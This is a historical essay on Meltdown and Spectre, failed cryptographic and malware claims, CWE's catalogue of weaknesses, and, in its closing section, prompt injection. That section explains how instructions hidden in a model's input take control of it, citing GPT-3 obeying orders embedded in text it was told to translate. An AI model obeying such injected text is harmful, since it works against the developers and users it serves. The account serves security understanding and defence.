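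Several groups improved on this in 2016. In *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR*, Fogh and Gruss (2016) located parts of the kernel with prefetch instructions, which prompt the processor to load data into the cache ahead of time. They told their audience that processor design was itself a security matter. Dmitry Evtyushkin and colleagues found that the branch predictor, the part of the processor that predicts which way a program will branch, also leaked addresses, and Felix Wilhelm extended their attack to the software that separates virtual machines. Another group tried every available method of closing such channels and found that x86 processors had no documented way to clear the branch predictor's records.

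Most readers took these results as attacks on randomization, which was only a mitigation. In May 2017, researchers at Graz University of Technology, including Daniel Gruss, Moritz Lipp and Michael Schwarz, published a fix called KAISER. It removed nearly all of the kernel's memory from a program's address space, so there was no layout left to measure. The Black Hat conference rejected their talk about it.

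### Fogh's failed experiment

Anders Fogh analysed malware at a German security company and studied processors mainly in his spare time. In August 2016 he suggested to Gruss that a program might be able to read the contents of kernel memory. Gruss replied that chipmakers would have found such a glaring hole in testing and would never have shipped the product, according to a Bloomberg reconstruction carried by the Taipei Times. In November Schwarz likewise said it would be too big a blunder by Intel to be possible. Around New Year Fogh saw that speculative execution might make this possible. In March 2017 he proposed a joint project to the Graz group, but everybody was busy and, by his account, sceptical, himself included. Thomas Dullien, who developed the theory of weird machines, encouraged him to continue.

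On 28 July, Fogh (2017) reported in *Negative Result* that he had tried and failed to read kernel memory from user mode. His post set out four conditions for such an attack to work. After a forbidden read, the processor must go on running later instructions, and those instructions must run before the processor cancels them. They must also be able to change the cache, and they must receive the forbidden data.

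He could not test the first three conditions separately, so he tested them together on a laptop processor. He had a cancelled instruction load a known memory location, then timed an ordinary read of the same location. The read took 71 clock cycles on average, against 286 without the cancelled instruction, so the first three conditions held. To test the fourth, he let the value in kernel memory determine which location the cancelled instruction would load. The location he expected never appeared in the cache, and he concluded that Intel's processor was supplying a zero instead of the real value.

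Fogh explained why he was still worried under the heading "Pandoras box". He called it "truly bad news" that a program could observe the results of speculative work the processor had thrown away, and that speculation continued past a violation of the barrier between programs and the kernel.

By listing his conditions, Fogh showed other researchers that three of the four obstacles were gone and which one was left. A bare report that the attack didn't work would have been of little use. One success is enough to show that a processor can leak, but his failure on the fourth condition involved only one processor and one method. Lipp and colleagues later showed that the data did get through on many Intel processors.

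The post also discouraged some researchers, who took the failure as further evidence that nobody could steal data this way. Its warning about Pandora's box drew little response. But in Dresden, Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer working at Cyberus Technology, a small company, discussed the post with friends one evening in late November. He went home and tried the idea, and by two in the morning he had code that supported it.

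### Four discoveries in eight months

Jann Horn, a 22-year-old at Google's Project Zero, the team behind the first Rowhammer exploit, had discovered the flaws first. In late April 2017 he was reading Intel's manuals to find out how the hardware would handle some demanding code. According to Davies (2018), in *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History*, Intel had openly documented in them that data fetched on a wrong guess stays in the processor's cache. Horn realized that an attacker might be able to recover that data. Wilhelm, by then a colleague at Google, showed him the work on branch predictors. Earlier attackers had observed the predictor to learn about a program, and Horn saw that an attacker could also train the predictor to steer the program.

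Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, eight weeks before Fogh's post. Fogh has stressed that Horn had no access to his work.

Paul Kocher, who had published the first timing attack on RSA in 1996, left a full-time job at the chip company Rambus in 2017 and began to study how processor designers had sacrificed security for speed. He and his colleagues found Spectre, and learned only after reporting it that Project Zero had found much of the same.

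The Graz group returned to Fogh's idea because of KAISER, their own fix. In the autumn they noticed that engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working hard to get it into Linux. People who propose a change to Linux normally explain its purpose, but some of these engineers did not. In one test at Amazon, a patch increased the time for certain operations by about 400 percent, yet the company still wanted every Linux user to have it. Nobody would accept such a slowdown just to hide the kernel's position. Gruss and Schwarz concluded that the companies knew of a much worse attack, and on 3 December the group ran the tests that Fogh had proposed to them in the spring. Meltdown worked, though Schwarz recalled that they first thought they had made a mistake.

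Graz and Cyberus both reported the problem to Intel within a day or so. On 13 December Intel replied that Horn and others had already reported it. Intel was reluctant to let the two groups take part, but agreed when they pressed.

Secrecy had failed for a reason that is hard to avoid with open-source software. A fix has to be public before it reaches users, and capable observers can infer the flaw from the fix, or even from the effort large companies put into it.

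### Why then?

Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, argues that Meltdown was ripe for discovery. He compares processor research to mapping unknown country, where everyone starts from the same published map and so tends to explore the same frontier. By the end of 2016, researchers knew that the processor did more work than necessary when it refused a read, that branch prediction leaked information, and that other parts of the processor might leak as well. Meltdown was an unexplored area surrounded by these findings. Fogh's own experience offers some support, since he and Gruss had repeatedly found the same things at the same time before they decided to work together.

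This explains why the discoveries came close together, but not why they came so late, when most of the ingredients had been public since 2005. In an interview, *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years*, Fogh said that around 2000, software flaws were so easy to find that researchers had little reason to take on a processor, whose workings they could not inspect directly. Rewards for reporting processor flaws were also small, often about $1,000. As software improved and more people entered the field, some researchers turned to hardware. Hackaday adds that caches had moved onto the chip and become faster while main memory lagged behind, which made the difference between a cached and an uncached read much easier to measure in 2017 than in 1995.

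The replies Fogh got from Graz suggest another cause. Competent specialists did not run a test that would have taken a few days, because they trusted Intel to have run it already.

The discoveries were also less of a coincidence than they first appear. Prescher started from Fogh's post. The Graz group had heard Fogh's proposal and then saw the patches, which existed because Horn had reported the flaws. Only two discoveries, Horn's and that of Kocher's group, are not known to have been prompted by the others. Gruss said that Horn had worked "from scratch", but Horn acknowledged earlier timing research, including Gruss's.

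Later events support Fogh's view that researchers who share the same knowledge tend to make the same discoveries. In January 2018 two teams separately found Foreshadow, an attack related to Meltdown that reads data from the protected enclaves of Intel processors. When Intel disclosed another group of leaks in May 2019, the credits listed people from eleven organisations.

### January 2018

The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. On 2 January The Register worked out from changes to Linux that Intel processors had a serious design flaw. The companies disclosed the flaws the next day, before all the patches were ready; Ubuntu, for example, had none. The joint response broke down within hours, when AMD said its products were at little or no risk shortly before Intel held a conference call about a problem for the whole industry.

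By then hardly anyone doubted the effect itself, and the public arguments were about blame, severity and repair. The experts who had doubted it in 2016 and 2017 had changed their minds when they ran the experiment, which anyone else could now run too. Haas saw computer science students leak data quickly once they knew the basic idea.

Intel's first response emphasized that its chips were "operating as designed". *When Performance Is Pursued Above All*, in Communications of the ACM, remarked that this may have been the problem. The phrase was accurate in that the chips still computed every program's official results correctly. It was a much better defence against Spectre than against Meltdown. No manual had guaranteed that the processor would undo changes to the cache after a wrong guess, and every major manufacturer had built processors that left those changes in place. But Meltdown defeated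 a permission check whose whole purpose was to keep programs out of kernel memory. The original Meltdown attack also did not work on AMD's processors, which ran instructions out of order too, so Intel could not say that the leak was an unavoidable result of making processors fast.

In 2005, Linus Torvalds wrote that nobody cared about Percival's covert channel. On 3 January 2018, he told the Linux kernel list that somebody at Intel needed to admit there was a problem instead of writing "PR blurbs that say that everything works as designed".

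Other commentators went further and called Intel's engineers either idiots or conspirators. Hackaday thought they had probably made a reasonable trade-off in 1995, since it took twenty years for anyone to exploit it. One of its readers imagined the original design meeting, in which someone asks whether the processor should check permissions on a guessed path and a colleague says there is no need, because no program will ever see the value.

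CERT/CC first advised people to replace their processors, but within about a day it revised its note to recommend installing updates. CERT/CC was right at first that updates could not remove the flaw from the hardware, but people could not follow its original advice because nobody was selling a comparable processor without Spectre. Mitigations were the only option.

Some analysts called Meltdown and Spectre catastrophic, but Meltdown's published severity score was only 5.6 out of 10, partly because an attacker must first be able to run code on the machine. That condition is easy to meet on a rented server or in a browser. Kocher conceded that Spectre was hard to carry out, but thought it no harder than many attacks that people regularly used. Haas wrote in 2019 that he knew of no criminals who had used either flaw. He said this was because the main repairs were ready early and thieves had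 simpler methods. Both explanations are plausible. The alarm was justified if the repairs prevented attacks, but partly excessive if criminals were never interested.

People also disagreed about how the companies had handled the secret. The embargo lasted seven months, although the Graz group expected 90 days. Horn told a conference that he heard nothing from Intel between his report and early December, but a Google spokesman said that the two had been in regular contact. In late January 2018, the press reported that Intel had told Chinese technology companies about the flaws before it told the United States government.

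### One flaw repaired, the other contained

KAISER was written for a different purpose, but it blocked Meltdown almost completely. It removed kernel memory from a program's address space, so the program could not read that memory before the permission check took effect. Linux adopted an improved version, and *The Story of Meltdown and Spectre* (Horn and Gruss, 2018) describes how Microsoft and Apple built the same idea into Windows and macOS. The change slowed some workloads by 5 to 30 percent. Intel later corrected the permission check in new processors, which no longer need the software fix.

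Spectre has no comparable repair, because the wrong guesses it exploits are part of how fast processors normally work. Programmers can make the processor wait at a vulnerable branch instead of guessing, but they have to find every such branch, and Kocher pointed out that a program with one missed branch still works perfectly in tests. Google's engineers devised Retpoline, which replaces a vulnerable jump with a sequence of instructions in which a wrong guess is of no use to an attacker. Haas notes that attackers could use the same technique to make other attacks more efficient.

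Browser makers first tried making their clocks less precise. This only raises the number of measurements an attacker needs, as Kocher had calculated in 1996 for random delays. In 2019, Google engineers who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine concluded that software alone could not repair Spectre on existing hardware. They found that hostile code could read everything in its own address space, whatever rules the programming language enforced. Chrome therefore puts different websites in separate processes, so that a hostile page can reach fewer secrets.

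Randal writes that the widely used mitigations, even in combination, protect against only a small subset of the variants, and that the older ones remain the most popular although they are slower and less effective than newer proposals. She reasons that almost any predictor in a processor can supply the wrong guess and almost any hidden state can leak data, so each mitigation covers only one of a great many combinations.

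### A classification that predicted new variants

By late 2018 researchers had published so many variants, under such inconsistent names, that it was hard to tell which were really different. In November a group from Graz and several other universities classified them in a tree that divides first by cause. In Spectre-type attacks the transient instructions follow a wrong prediction, and in Meltdown-type attacks they follow a forbidden operation. The Spectre branch then divides by which predictor the attacker exploits and how the attacker trains it. The attacker can train it from inside the victim's address space or from another one, and with the same jump instruction or a different one that the predictor confuses with it, which gives four methods for most predictors. The Meltdown branch divides by which kind of error the processor raises too late.

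The researchers tested the places in the tree that had no known attack. They found two new Meltdown-type leaks, one involving a feature that locks regions of memory and one involving an instruction that checks the limits of a list. They also tried several other kinds of error, including division by zero and misaligned reads, and found no leak. The second leak also worked on AMD processors, which ended the belief that AMD was immune to all Meltdown-type attacks. Publishing the failures, as Fogh had published his, let others see which places had already been searched.

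The group complained that many defences blocked one way of getting the data out but left the cause alone. This was partly because people disagreed about what to call the class. Intel described the attacks as side channel methods and contrasted them with buffer overflows, because a side channel does not directly influence a program's execution or change its data. That is true of the final step, in which the attacker times the cache, but Randal argues that both attacks begin by inducing a fault, much as the Bellcore researchers had proposed for smart cards, and only then use a side channel to collect the result. Gruss (2019) urged people to avoid the phrase "speculative side-channel attacks" because it does not distinguish between ordinary cache attacks, mispredictions, and flaws like Meltdown. The name matters because an engineer who thinks of Spectre as a cache problem will try to fix the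 cache, and an attacker can then use another shared part of the processor. CWE did not add dedicated entries for flaws of this kind until 2024.

### Contracts between hardware and software

Kocher and colleagues wrote in their first paper on Spectre that a sound solution would require new processor designs and new rules about what a processor may leak. With such rules, programmers could know which precautions are enough, and manufacturers could no longer defend a leaking chip by saying that it works as designed.

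Researchers have since stated such rules mathematically, as hardware-software contracts. Let C(p, x) be everything that the contract allows program p to reveal when it runs on the data x, and let H(p, x) be everything an attacker can measure when p runs on the real processor. The processor honours the contract if, for every program p and any two sets of data x and y,

C(p, x) = C(p, y) implies H(p, x) = H(p, y).

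If two secrets are indistinguishable under the contract, it must be impossible to tell them apart by measuring the hardware. A contract can forbid any leak from discarded work, or it can permit certain leaks and leave programmers to guard against them. Proving that a complete modern processor satisfies a contract is very difficult. By 2023 Randal knew of only one manufacturer, ARM, that had formally proved some of its designs free of Meltdown.

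A contract is also useful for testing. A program can generate random code and pairs of inputs, run them on a real processor, and report any pair for which the processor breaks the contract. The test doesn't rely on descriptions of existing variants, so it can find a leak that nobody has named. Researchers from Microsoft and ETH Zurich tested AMD processors this way, and their results led AMD to disclose a new group of leaks, the transient scheduler attacks, in July 2025.

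Other variants disclosed in 2025 exploited features that manufacturers had added since the first attacks, some of them as protection. In January a team including Daniel Genkin and Yuval Yarom, two of the discoverers of Spectre, described attacks on recent Apple processors, which guess the address that a memory read will use or even the value it will return. In May researchers at ETH Zurich got around Intel's hardware defence against the second form of Spectre. The defence labels each branch predictor record with the privilege level of the code that created it. But the processor updates these records after a slight delay, and if it switches from a program to the kernel in the meantime, the program's record can receive the kernel's label. The flaw affected Intel's PC processors back to the ninth Core generation, released in 2018, and Intel fixed it with an update to the processors' internal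 code.

In September the same university published VMScape, an attack in which a rented virtual machine reads secrets from the program that manages it on the host computer. Existing defences separated the virtual machine from the host's kernel, but not fully from this program. Linux now clears the branch predictor before it returns from a virtual machine to that program.

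## Claims that failed or were overstated, 2013 to 2024

The flaws described so far were all real, and most people who doubted them were wrong about something. This is partly a selection effect, because histories of security mostly cover the discoveries that held up. Suppose 100 people each announce a startling flaw and 20 of them are right. Someone who doubts every announcement is right 80 times, but only their 20 mistakes will appear in a history of the real flaws.

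Specialists forget failed claims too. In April 2024, a claim to solve lattice problems, the mathematical puzzles behind many newer encryption systems, with a quantum computer was in the news. A reader asked Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing, whether anyone had made a plausible claim of this kind before. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, replied that he remembered none that seemed anywhere near as plausible. Other readers reminded him of a 2016 claim that his own blog had discussed, by Lior Eldar and Peter Shor, the inventor of the best-known quantum algorithm. That claim had looked plausible for about a day, until Oded Regev pointed out the mistake.

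### badBIOS, 2013

In October 2013 Dragos Ruiu, the security consultant behind the Pwn2Own hacking competition, said that malware he called badBIOS had been infecting his laboratory for three years. Goodin (2013) reports in *Meet "badBIOS," the mysterious Mac and PC malware that jumps airgaps* that the trouble began when a MacBook Air changed its own firmware and then refused to start from a CD. Ruiu believed the malware ran on Windows, Mac OS, Linux and OpenBSD, and survived replacement of the disk and firmware. He also described a machine with no network connection that kept exchanging data until he removed its speaker and microphone, and he concluded that his computers were communicating by high-pitched sound.

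Ruiu's reputation made people take the story seriously, but Infosecurity Magazine's *BadBIOS* pointed out that nobody else had seen any sign of the malware. Ruiu gave some of his data to other researchers. Tavis Ormandy checked disk images and font files and found nothing suspicious. Arrigo Triulzi, who also examined the data, said that either he was less skilled than people thought or there was nothing there. His remark comes from a second Ars Technica article, published five days after the first and reposted by l33tdawg (2013) as *Researcher skepticism grows over badBIOS malware claims*.

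Several commenters on a blog post by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2013) doubted the claim about communication by sound. One thought that ordinary speakers could carry a few kilobits per second at best, and another said that a ten-dollar microphone and cheap software would settle the question. But *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (Hanspach and Goetz, 2014) describes a working network of computers that exchanged data by inaudible sound and could relay it from one machine to the next.

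This confirmed one part of Ruiu's account but gave little support to the rest. A covert channel needs a cooperating program at each end, so sound alone would not have infected a clean machine. Most of the malware's other supposed abilities also had some precedent, which let people defend the story one piece at a time, but those precedents did not show that anyone had combined them all and used them on Ruiu. Nobody ever produced a copy of the malware or reproduced the infection, and one blogger who had given Ruiu the benefit of the doubt later wrote that Ruiu had admitted he was mistaken.

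### Schnorr's factoring method, 2021

In March 2021 the German mathematician Claus Peter Schnorr claimed in a paper that he had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Its summary included the sentence "This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem". Some readers suspected a forgery until others confirmed that Schnorr had written the paper.

To factor a number N, the method starts with a list of n small primes and looks for whole numbers u and v such that u and u − vN are both products of primes on the list. Somebody who collects slightly more than n of these relations can usually combine them into two numbers x and y for which

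x² − y² is a multiple of N.

The greatest common divisor of x − y and N is then often a nontrivial factor of N. Schnorr searched for relations in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some points correspond to values of u very close to vN. The remainder is then small, so it is more likely to be a product of small primes. The grid has roughly as many dimensions as there are primes on the list, and the search becomes extremely slow as that number grows, so the claim depended on how few dimensions were enough.

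Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist at the Dutch research institute CWI, tested Schnorr's factoring method within days by programming it from the version of the paper dated 3 March and counting the relations it found. Too few of the lattice points gave a relation. Ducas concluded that the method would need far more dimensions than Schnorr had claimed, making it much slower than existing factoring methods.

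Others asked for a simpler test. One contributor to a Physics Forums discussion, *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms "destroys RSA"*, wrote that factoring a number from the public lists of large unfactored numbers would be more convincing. Schnorr's paper included no such factorization, which anyone could have checked with a single multiplication. Reviewers also found errors by reading the paper. Microsec's *RSA's not dead yet* mentions a bound that used n(n + 1)/2 instead of n!, which for n = 10 gives 55 instead of 3,628,800.

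The general approach, which Schnorr first proposed in 1991, was respectable. Ducas (2021) discussed it in a talk that May, *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices*, and left the new paper for its reviewers to assess.

### Chen's quantum algorithm, 2024

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA with Shor's algorithm, so the American standards agency NIST has been selecting replacements. Most of them rely on lattice problems, including one called learning with errors. The attacker sees many equations of the form

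b = a·s + e (mod q),

where a is a known list of n numbers, s is a secret list of the same length and e is a small random error. Without the errors, school algebra would reveal s. With them, nobody knows an efficient method.

On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University claimed, in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024), that a quantum computer could solve the learning with errors problem in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the dimension n. The algorithm requires the modulus q to be large enough compared with the errors. Chen stated that it did not break the schemes NIST had selected. With errors of constant size, q must be at least about n². In the middle version of Kyber, NIST's choice for exchanging keys, n is 768 and n² is 589,824, but q is only 3,329. Aaronson thought that a correct result would still leave such systems precarious,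 because a modest improvement might break them.

D P (2024) asked about the paper on NIST's public forum the same day. Some participants began comparing n² with the q of another selected scheme, Dilithium. Divesh Aggarwal told them that this was premature and that checking whether the result was correct mattered most.

Chen's paper was hard to check because it was 63 pages long and its nine-step algorithm used tools unfamiliar to most specialists. Aaronson asked the leading experts, and none was ready to give a verdict. Hans Heum, who worked between the two fields, set up an online chat server where lattice and quantum researchers could read the paper together, and 400 people joined in two days. Shmueli raised an early objection in *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*. The algorithm seemed to require about log n numbers, none larger than log n and no two with a common factor,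 and there are not enough such numbers. Between 2 and 100, for example, one can choose at most 25. Shmueli said that different parameters might solve this, and Chen replied that it was not a problem.

On 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. The first eight steps prepare a quantum state, and the ninth was supposed to extract information about the secret from it. As Schneier explains in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Chen wrongly believed that a certain wave function was periodic. Chen added a note to the paper the same day, saying the step "contains a bug, which I don't know how to fix" and that the main claim no longer held. He left the rest in place in case others could use its ideas.

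When Chen's paper came out, Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, advised people to be suspicious of quantum algorithms until somebody could run them. No existing quantum computer could run this one, but readers could find the error without running it because the error was in the mathematics. Chen had also published a small program that drew the quantum states for a two-dimensional example, but it covered only steps one to eight, so it could not have exposed the error in step nine.

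Cryptographers disagreed about whether the failed attack mattered. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, thought it was psychologically significant because it showed how much people still had to learn about quantum attacks on lattices. Craig Gentry, who had used lattices to invent a way to compute on encrypted data, said in effect that an attack that does not work changes nothing. Gentry was right about the security of existing systems, but Shamir's point helps explain why researchers kept trying. *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing* (Apon, 2025) rebutted a later paper that built on Chen's algorithm.

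In August 2026, three months before results found by AI brought lattices back into the news, Simon (2026) made a similar claim in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. Daniel Simon's 1994 algorithm had inspired Shor's, and he had discussed the new paper with several leading specialists, including Vidick. Readers had found gaps in the proof by 9 August, according to a timeline in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Six days later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, proved that the algorithm could not work, so repairing Simon's proof would not save it. Simon had thanked one of the three, Seyoon Ragavan, for help with his paper. They also released a version of their argument for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Simon posted a revised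 paper in October, but the refutation remains valid.

### The AMD flaws, 2018

On 13 March 2018, ten weeks after the disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre, CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli company, announced 13 vulnerabilities in AMD's processors and chipsets. It had given AMD one day's notice instead of the usual 90 (Cutress, 2018, *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice*). AMD called the short notice "unusual" and said it had never heard of the company, according to Fox Business' *Chip Flaws Could Be Big Trouble for AMD*.

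The announcement of the AMD flaws came with its own website and names such as Ryzenfall and Masterkey, but no real technical detail. Unusually for a security warning, it also included a statement that the report was not investment advice. Tenable's *AMD Flaws Acknowledged* said that the announcement would have been hard to take seriously if another security company, Trail of Bits, had not vouched for it.

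CTS Labs paid Trail of Bits to review its findings before publication and supplied a full report with proof-of-concept code. In AnandTech's *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, CTS Labs said the reviewers had verified every claim. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) was more cautious. It confirmed that the code worked as described on the hardware they had tested, but left the final judgement of its impact to AMD.

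A week after CTS-Labs announced the flaws, AMD agreed that they were real. According to AnandTech's *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (2018), AMD promised updates within weeks. CTS-Labs replied that some fixes would take months and accused AMD of downplaying the flaws.

Severity was a better ground for criticism. Dark Reading's *AMD Processor Flaws Real, But Limited* quotes Linus Torvalds, who mocked the warning that an attacker who replaces a computer's start-up software might cause a security problem. Dan Guido, the head of Trail of Bits, saw no immediate risk for most users and attributed the flaws to simple programming mistakes. The flaws were real, but they were neither new in kind nor urgent for most people. They were also badly announced, and readers could fairly complain about the website and the short notice, but those who took these as signs of a hoax were wrong.

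### The break of SIKE, 2022

SIKE, a non-lattice candidate in NIST's competition, advanced to the fourth round in July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack on it and a program that ran the attack on an ordinary computer. Doge Protocol (2022) reported the attack on NIST's forum on 30 July, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. The program broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, and the largest in 20 hours and 37 minutes. The researchers later reduced the time for the smallest version to about ten minutes.

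David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, replied 14 minutes after the forum post that the result was "legitimate, and very impressive". He had evidently already read the paper, since he said he had been waiting for its authors to announce it. On 1 August, Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, prepared a live demonstration on a $50,000 Microsoft challenge, which the program needed less than five minutes to solve. He wrote in his slides, "This is not a theoretical attack". NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes how others rewrote the program for a different mathematics package about a week after its release.

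The theory behind the attack relied on an unproved assumption that seemed almost always to hold. This would have mattered a great deal in a paper like Chen's, where readers had only the proof, but the program that attacked SIKE recovered secret keys that anyone could confirm were correct. Jao suggested a change to SIKE that might stop the attack, but warned that attacks only get better. Eleven days later, another participant pointed to a two-page paper that claimed to break the changed version too.

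### Checking the five claims

| Claim | What others could check | Who checked it | Result and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| badBIOS | disk images and other data | Triulzi, Ormandy and others | nothing found after five days; never reproduced |
| Schnorr's method | an algorithm they could program | Ducas | failed within days |
| Chen's algorithm | a 63-page proof | Wu, Vidick and many other readers | error found in eight days |
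| AMD flaws | private code and a full report | Trail of Bits, then AMD | confirmed before publication, then by AMD a week later |
| SIKE break | a public program | Jao, Sutherland, NCC Group and others | accepted within two days |

Reputation was a poor guide to which claims were true. Ruiu, Schnorr and Chen were all serious researchers, while CTS Labs was unknown and its behavior invited suspicion. The form of the evidence mattered more. A recovered key or a factor of a large number is easy to check, even without understanding how it was obtained. Only a few people can check a long proof in a new area, and Aaronson noted that judging a difficult algorithm has often taken weeks or months. Checking Chen's paper took only eight days, but that depended on hundreds of people giving up their time to read it.

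Ruiu's claim was the hardest to settle because it concerned the behaviour of machines in one laboratory. Other researchers could report finding nothing but could not rule out that the malware had hidden or deleted itself, as Ruiu said it did. They reasonably left it to him to produce better evidence.

These five cases were selected, so they cannot be used to estimate how often startling claims fail. They show that careful doubt need not delay acceptance of a true claim for long if the finder supplies something others can run. But somebody still has to run it, and checking a claim usually takes more work than making one. This imbalance later became a serious burden for maintainers when people began sending them large numbers of false reports written with AI.

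## Prompt injection and the catalogues of weaknesses, 2006 to 2026

Even after specialists accept that a new kind of flaw is real, they need a shared name and definition for it before scanners can report it or courses can teach it. CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, has provided these since 2006. Prompt injection, in which text in a language model's input takes control of the model's behaviour, entered the catalogue in 2024, while people still disagreed about what kind of flaw it was.

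### From a list of bugs to a list of mistakes

MITRE began sorting flaws into rough groups in 1999, when it launched CVE. MITRE's *History* explains that these groups were too coarse to describe what different code-scanning tools could find. In 2005, as part of a US government project to evaluate such tools, MITRE sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into 290 types. The first draft of CWE, which MITRE (2007) dates to March 2006, combined this list with classifications by Microsoft, several security companies and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers.

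MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that, in some circumstances, "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The entries form a tree with four levels, called pillar, class, base and variant. A class entry specifies one or two things about a weakness, such as the behaviour or the resource involved. A base entry specifies two or three, and a variant usually applies to one language or technology. Prompt injection is a base entry under the class command injection, in which outside text becomes part of a command.

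### How a weakness becomes an entry

Anyone can propose a CWE entry through a web form. According to MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE*, the submitter first provides contact details, a description, related weaknesses and references. If the CWE team accepts the idea, the submitter fills in more than ten further fields. CWE's *Guidelines for Content Submissions* list what a finished entry needs, including how the mistake gets into a product, its consequences, possible remedies, examples of faulty and corrected code, and, where known, real cases with CVE numbers. The name should describe the mistake, and the summary should not focus on the attack, the missing defence or the damage.

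These requirements are reasonable but hard for a new class to meet. Its finder often starts with a working attack and may not yet know what mistake made it possible. Few real cases have CVE numbers, because nobody has been looking for them. The guidelines warn that newly discovered weaknesses may need original research that the team cannot do quickly, and that one addition to a poorly developed part of the tree can force changes to many other entries. The work can also involve many people. In October 2026, MITRE thanked 26 contributors, many from chip companies and universities, for a single entry about chips that behave differently from their simulations.

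CWE covered only software until version 4.0, which US-CERT's *New CWE List of Common Security Weaknesses* announced in February 2020. MITRE cites Rowhammer, Meltdown and Spectre among its reasons for adding hardware. Four years later, it added entries for transient execution. According to Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out 4 Brand-New CWEs for Microprocessor Security Bugs*, competitors including Intel, AMD and Arm worked on them together. Bob Heinemann, who led the group, said it had reduced the root causes to four, and called the work some of the most technically challenging the programme had done.

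| Addition to CWE | Public demonstration | Date added | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware weaknesses | Rowhammer study, June 2014 | February 2020 | 5 years 8 months |
| Transient execution | Meltdown and Spectre, January 2018 | February 2024 | 6 years 1 month |
| Prompt injection | GPT-3 examples, September 2022 | November 2024 | 2 years 2 months |

The first lag is only a rough guide, because hardware is a whole field and Rowhammer is just the oldest example MITRE mentions. The third lag is easier to break down. According to *CWE-1427*, MITRE's entry on prompt injection, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry on 21 June 2024 and MITRE published it on 19 November. Review therefore took about five of the 26 months, and the other 21 had passed before Rattray submitted it.

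### What an entry makes possible, and what it hides

Scanners label their warnings with CWE numbers that other tools can use. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether a scanner's warnings were false alarms. The models did consistently better with instructions written for the particular CWE type than with general ones, and such instructions can be written only for a type that has been defined.

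The catalogue also lets people count vulnerabilities by type. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, reports a US government finding that 41.5 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that people had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier. Teachers can use the same names their students will meet at work. A company that pays for vulnerability reports, known as a bug bounty, can state which types it will pay for, though a finder whose report fits none of them may get nothing.

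The drawback is that a report with no matching entry easily ends up under the nearest one. The person filling in a CVE record may not have time to argue that none of the existing types fits. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a copy of an older entry in a public vulnerability database, illustrates how this can happen. The entry concerns recognition systems that altered inputs can fool, such as a car that misreads a doctored road sign, but it also mentions prompt injection. Misreading a sign and obeying an injected instruction are different failures, and a defence against one may not protect against the other.

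Misfiled reports then appear in the statistics as more examples of an old problem. MITRE's *2025 methodology* (2025) for its annual list of the most dangerous weaknesses used a keyword search to find records that might have the wrong type. The search flagged 9,468 records, or 24 percent of the total, though many of these may have been correct. Such a search can only suggest another existing type, so it cannot reveal a flaw that needs a new one.

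### Instructions and data in one prompt

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. To build an application, a developer writes instructions, such as "summarize this email", and joins the email to them in a single prompt. If I stands for the instructions and D for the email, the model calculates

p(next token | I followed by D).

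Because nothing in this calculation limits instructions to I, a sentence in the email that reads like an instruction can affect the output in the same way as the developer's words.

SQL injection looks similar to prompt injection at first. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the flaw occurs when a program pastes a visitor's text into a query and the database runs part of that text as a command. The standard repair is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value, whatever it contains. The repair for format string flaws works on the same principle.

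A language model has no second input of this kind. Developers can put markers around the email and train a model to give more weight to the instructions than to anything inside the markers. Both make the model less likely to obey the email, but neither guarantees that it won't.

The model's output also varies from one run to the next, so MITRE advises developers to repeat each test several times and to test again whenever the model changes. Suppose an attack works on one attempt in ten. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is

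0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so a vendor who tries a reported attack ten times without success has learned fairly little.

### From a translation trick to stolen data, 2022 to 2025

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was supposed to translate a text but obeyed an order in the text instead. He also tried warning the model in advance that the text might contain such orders. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). That week, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained it by comparing it to SQL injection.

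Willison saw where the comparison with SQL injection failed. Four days after naming prompt injection, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but had "no idea how to reliably beat" this one. His amusement was turning into concern because he wanted to build with language models and could not see how to secure them.

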